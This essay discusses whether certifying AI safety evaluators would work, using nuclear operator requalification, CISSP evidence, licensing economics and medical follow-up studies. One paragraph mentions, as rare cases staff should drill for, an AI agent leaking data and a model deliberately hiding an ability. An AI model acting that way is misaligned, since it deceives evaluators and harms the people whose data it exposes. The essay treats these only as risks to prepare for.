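The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires control room operators to keep taking exams after they are licensed. A licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. During that time, operators follow a requalification programme in cycles of up to two years, with a written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year, largely in a simulator. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must work under supervision before they can take the controls again.

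Operators need all this because normal work gives them little practice at the tasks that matter most. An operator could spend a whole career without seeing a reactor lose its coolant, so ordinary shifts neither maintain the skill of handling it nor reveal that the skill has faded. A doctor who treats pneumonia every week gets regular practice, which may be one reason why compulsory renewal did so little for internists. Plants also change their equipment and procedures, and operators can learn the changes safely in the simulator.

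The effect of licensing exams on safety is hard to measure. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from a UK government unit that worked on data and AI policy, describes accidents in aerospace and nuclear power as extremely rare and credits rules imposed from above. Those rules cover much more than operators, and accidents are too rare to check whether operators with higher exam scores have fewer of them. Regulators accept simulator performance as a substitute for accident records.

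Parts of AI safety work resemble control room work because staff must be ready for events they seldom see. A security team may rarely face an AI agent that leaks data on a large scale, and evaluators rarely meet a model that deliberately hides an ability. Yearly drills on such cases would make sense even for experienced staff. Most AI credentials require hours of continuing education for renewal, but these are a poor substitute for drills because nobody watches how the holder responds.

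CDEI also found that certification was consistently one of the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles and standards. It still recommended discussing certification early, so that the certification model could develop alongside them.

### The missing evidence in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the field closest to AI security and has had the CISSP certification for about three decades. A sound study of the CISSP would compare certified and uncertified staff with similar experience on measurable outcomes, such as the flaws they miss in a review or the breaches their employers suffer. A brief search of the web and research preprints found no such study, although insurers and large employers may have the records to do one.

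The existing evidence mostly concerns opinions, hiring and exam content. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 1,533 professionals in six countries, all of whom held at least one certification. Many said certification had improved their technical knowledge and job performance, but these gains are self-reported, and the survey had no uncertified group for comparison.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) lists the certifications and self-ratings of professionals who took part in a practical test. It argues that certifications are reliable signs of competence because employers prefer certified people and pay them more. This shows that employers trust certificates, but they might do so for lack of anything better. One participant with no certification listed had found a serious flaw in an application with at least 10,000 users.

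There is also some reason to doubt the exams' content. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) calls the CISSP and two similar exams "mostly informational, not conceptual". *A Framework for Mapping Organisational Workforce Knowledge Profile in Cyber Security* (2024) maps the CISSP's content and finds that human, organisational and regulatory subjects dominate. That may suit a security manager, but it prepares people poorly for attacking an AI model.

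*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) relates people's education and experience to how accurately they assess software flaws, and the same design could be used to study certificates. It also cites experiments in other fields in which experts did little better than novices on new kinds of problem, where the rules they had learned didn't help. New kinds of problem arise constantly in AI security, so even proof that the CISSP works in ordinary security wouldn't show that it works in AI security.

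### The economic case against licensing

Many economists, following Milton Friedman, argue that licensing mainly protects people who already have a licence by keeping competitors out, which raises prices and may not give customers better work. A White House review in 2015 found that licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%, and that only two of the 12 studies it examined linked stricter licensing to better quality. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung later compared workers on either side of US state borders and estimated that licensing cuts the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average.

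These figures describe legal bans on working without a licence, and many of the occupations covered pose little risk to the public. AI safety credentials are voluntary so far, but a voluntary certificate can work partly like a licence once employers require it. In 50.2% of the security job advertisements studied in *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025), employers expected some certification, most often the CISSP, whose exam costs about $749.

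Certifying bodies can also add to the burden on people already in a profession. *Board Certification* (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017) describes an open revolt by American internists in 2014, when the American Board of Internal Medicine began to require an assessment every two years on top of the ten-year exam.

Whether restricting entry would harm AI safety depends on what happens to the models that nobody has time to check. Suppose 14 good evaluators each find the serious fault in 80% of the models they review, six weaker ones find it in 50%, and everyone reviews ten models a year, each with one serious fault. Together they find 142 faults in 200 models. If the six cannot get certified and have to stop, the rest find 112 faults in 140 models, and 60 models go unreviewed.

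If developers release those 60 models anyway, the certificate has made things worse, because the models go out with 30 faults that the weaker evaluators would have caught. If developers have to wait for a review, fewer bad models get through, since the good evaluators miss 20% of faults and the mixed group misses 29%. Developers then face delays and higher fees, which might eventually attract more good evaluators. At present no general rule makes developers wait, so the case for excluding people is weak while skilled evaluators are scarce. A credential that informs clients without barring anyone avoids most of these problems.

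### What the medical studies needed

The follow-up studies of doctors depended on four conditions, and AI safety meets few of them.

| Condition | In medicine | In AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| A register of practitioners | Tamblyn's team matched exam records to two provincial registers | Issuers know their own candidates; no general register |
| A recorded outcome | Investigated complaints, deaths in hospital | No common record of missed faults |
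| Thousands of people | 1,744 to 9,340 doctors in the studies of complaints and deaths | Possible for AI security staff, unlikely for evaluators |
| A stable job | Doctors treated the same illnesses throughout | Methods for evaluating models change within a few years |

Registers matter because researchers have to find people again, including those who failed the exam. Australia has one national regulator for 14 health professions, so Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019) could analyse 715,415 practitioners at once in *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*. The register that the UK consortium is considering could eventually help in the same way if it recorded exam scores as well as names.

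Bad outcomes are uncommon, so a study needs many people to show whether exam scores predict them. If an issuer followed 300 evaluators for three years and regulators upheld complaints at the Canadian rate of 3.1 per 100 people a year, there would be about 28 complaints. If 17 were against the lower-scoring half and 11 against the other half, the lower half's rate would be 1.5 times as high. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 3.3, which includes 1, so the scores might not predict complaints at all.

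The hardest problem is that AI safety work keeps changing. Tamblyn's team could wait a decade for results because talking to a frightened patient was much the same in 2005 as in 1993. By the time a ten-year study of AI evaluators ended, the exam and most of the methods it covered would no longer be in use.

ABIM's design is faster because it compares new scores with past results. An issuer could ask candidates for reports they wrote in the previous two years, have reviewers who don't know the scores recheck a sample, and count the faults each candidate missed. This would create the missing record of outcomes and give far more data per person than waiting for complaints. Many reports concern unreleased models, so developers might have to host the rechecking themselves to protect confidentiality. The issuer should also let outside researchers analyse the scores, unlike the USMLE, whose critics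 still can't analyse its scores.
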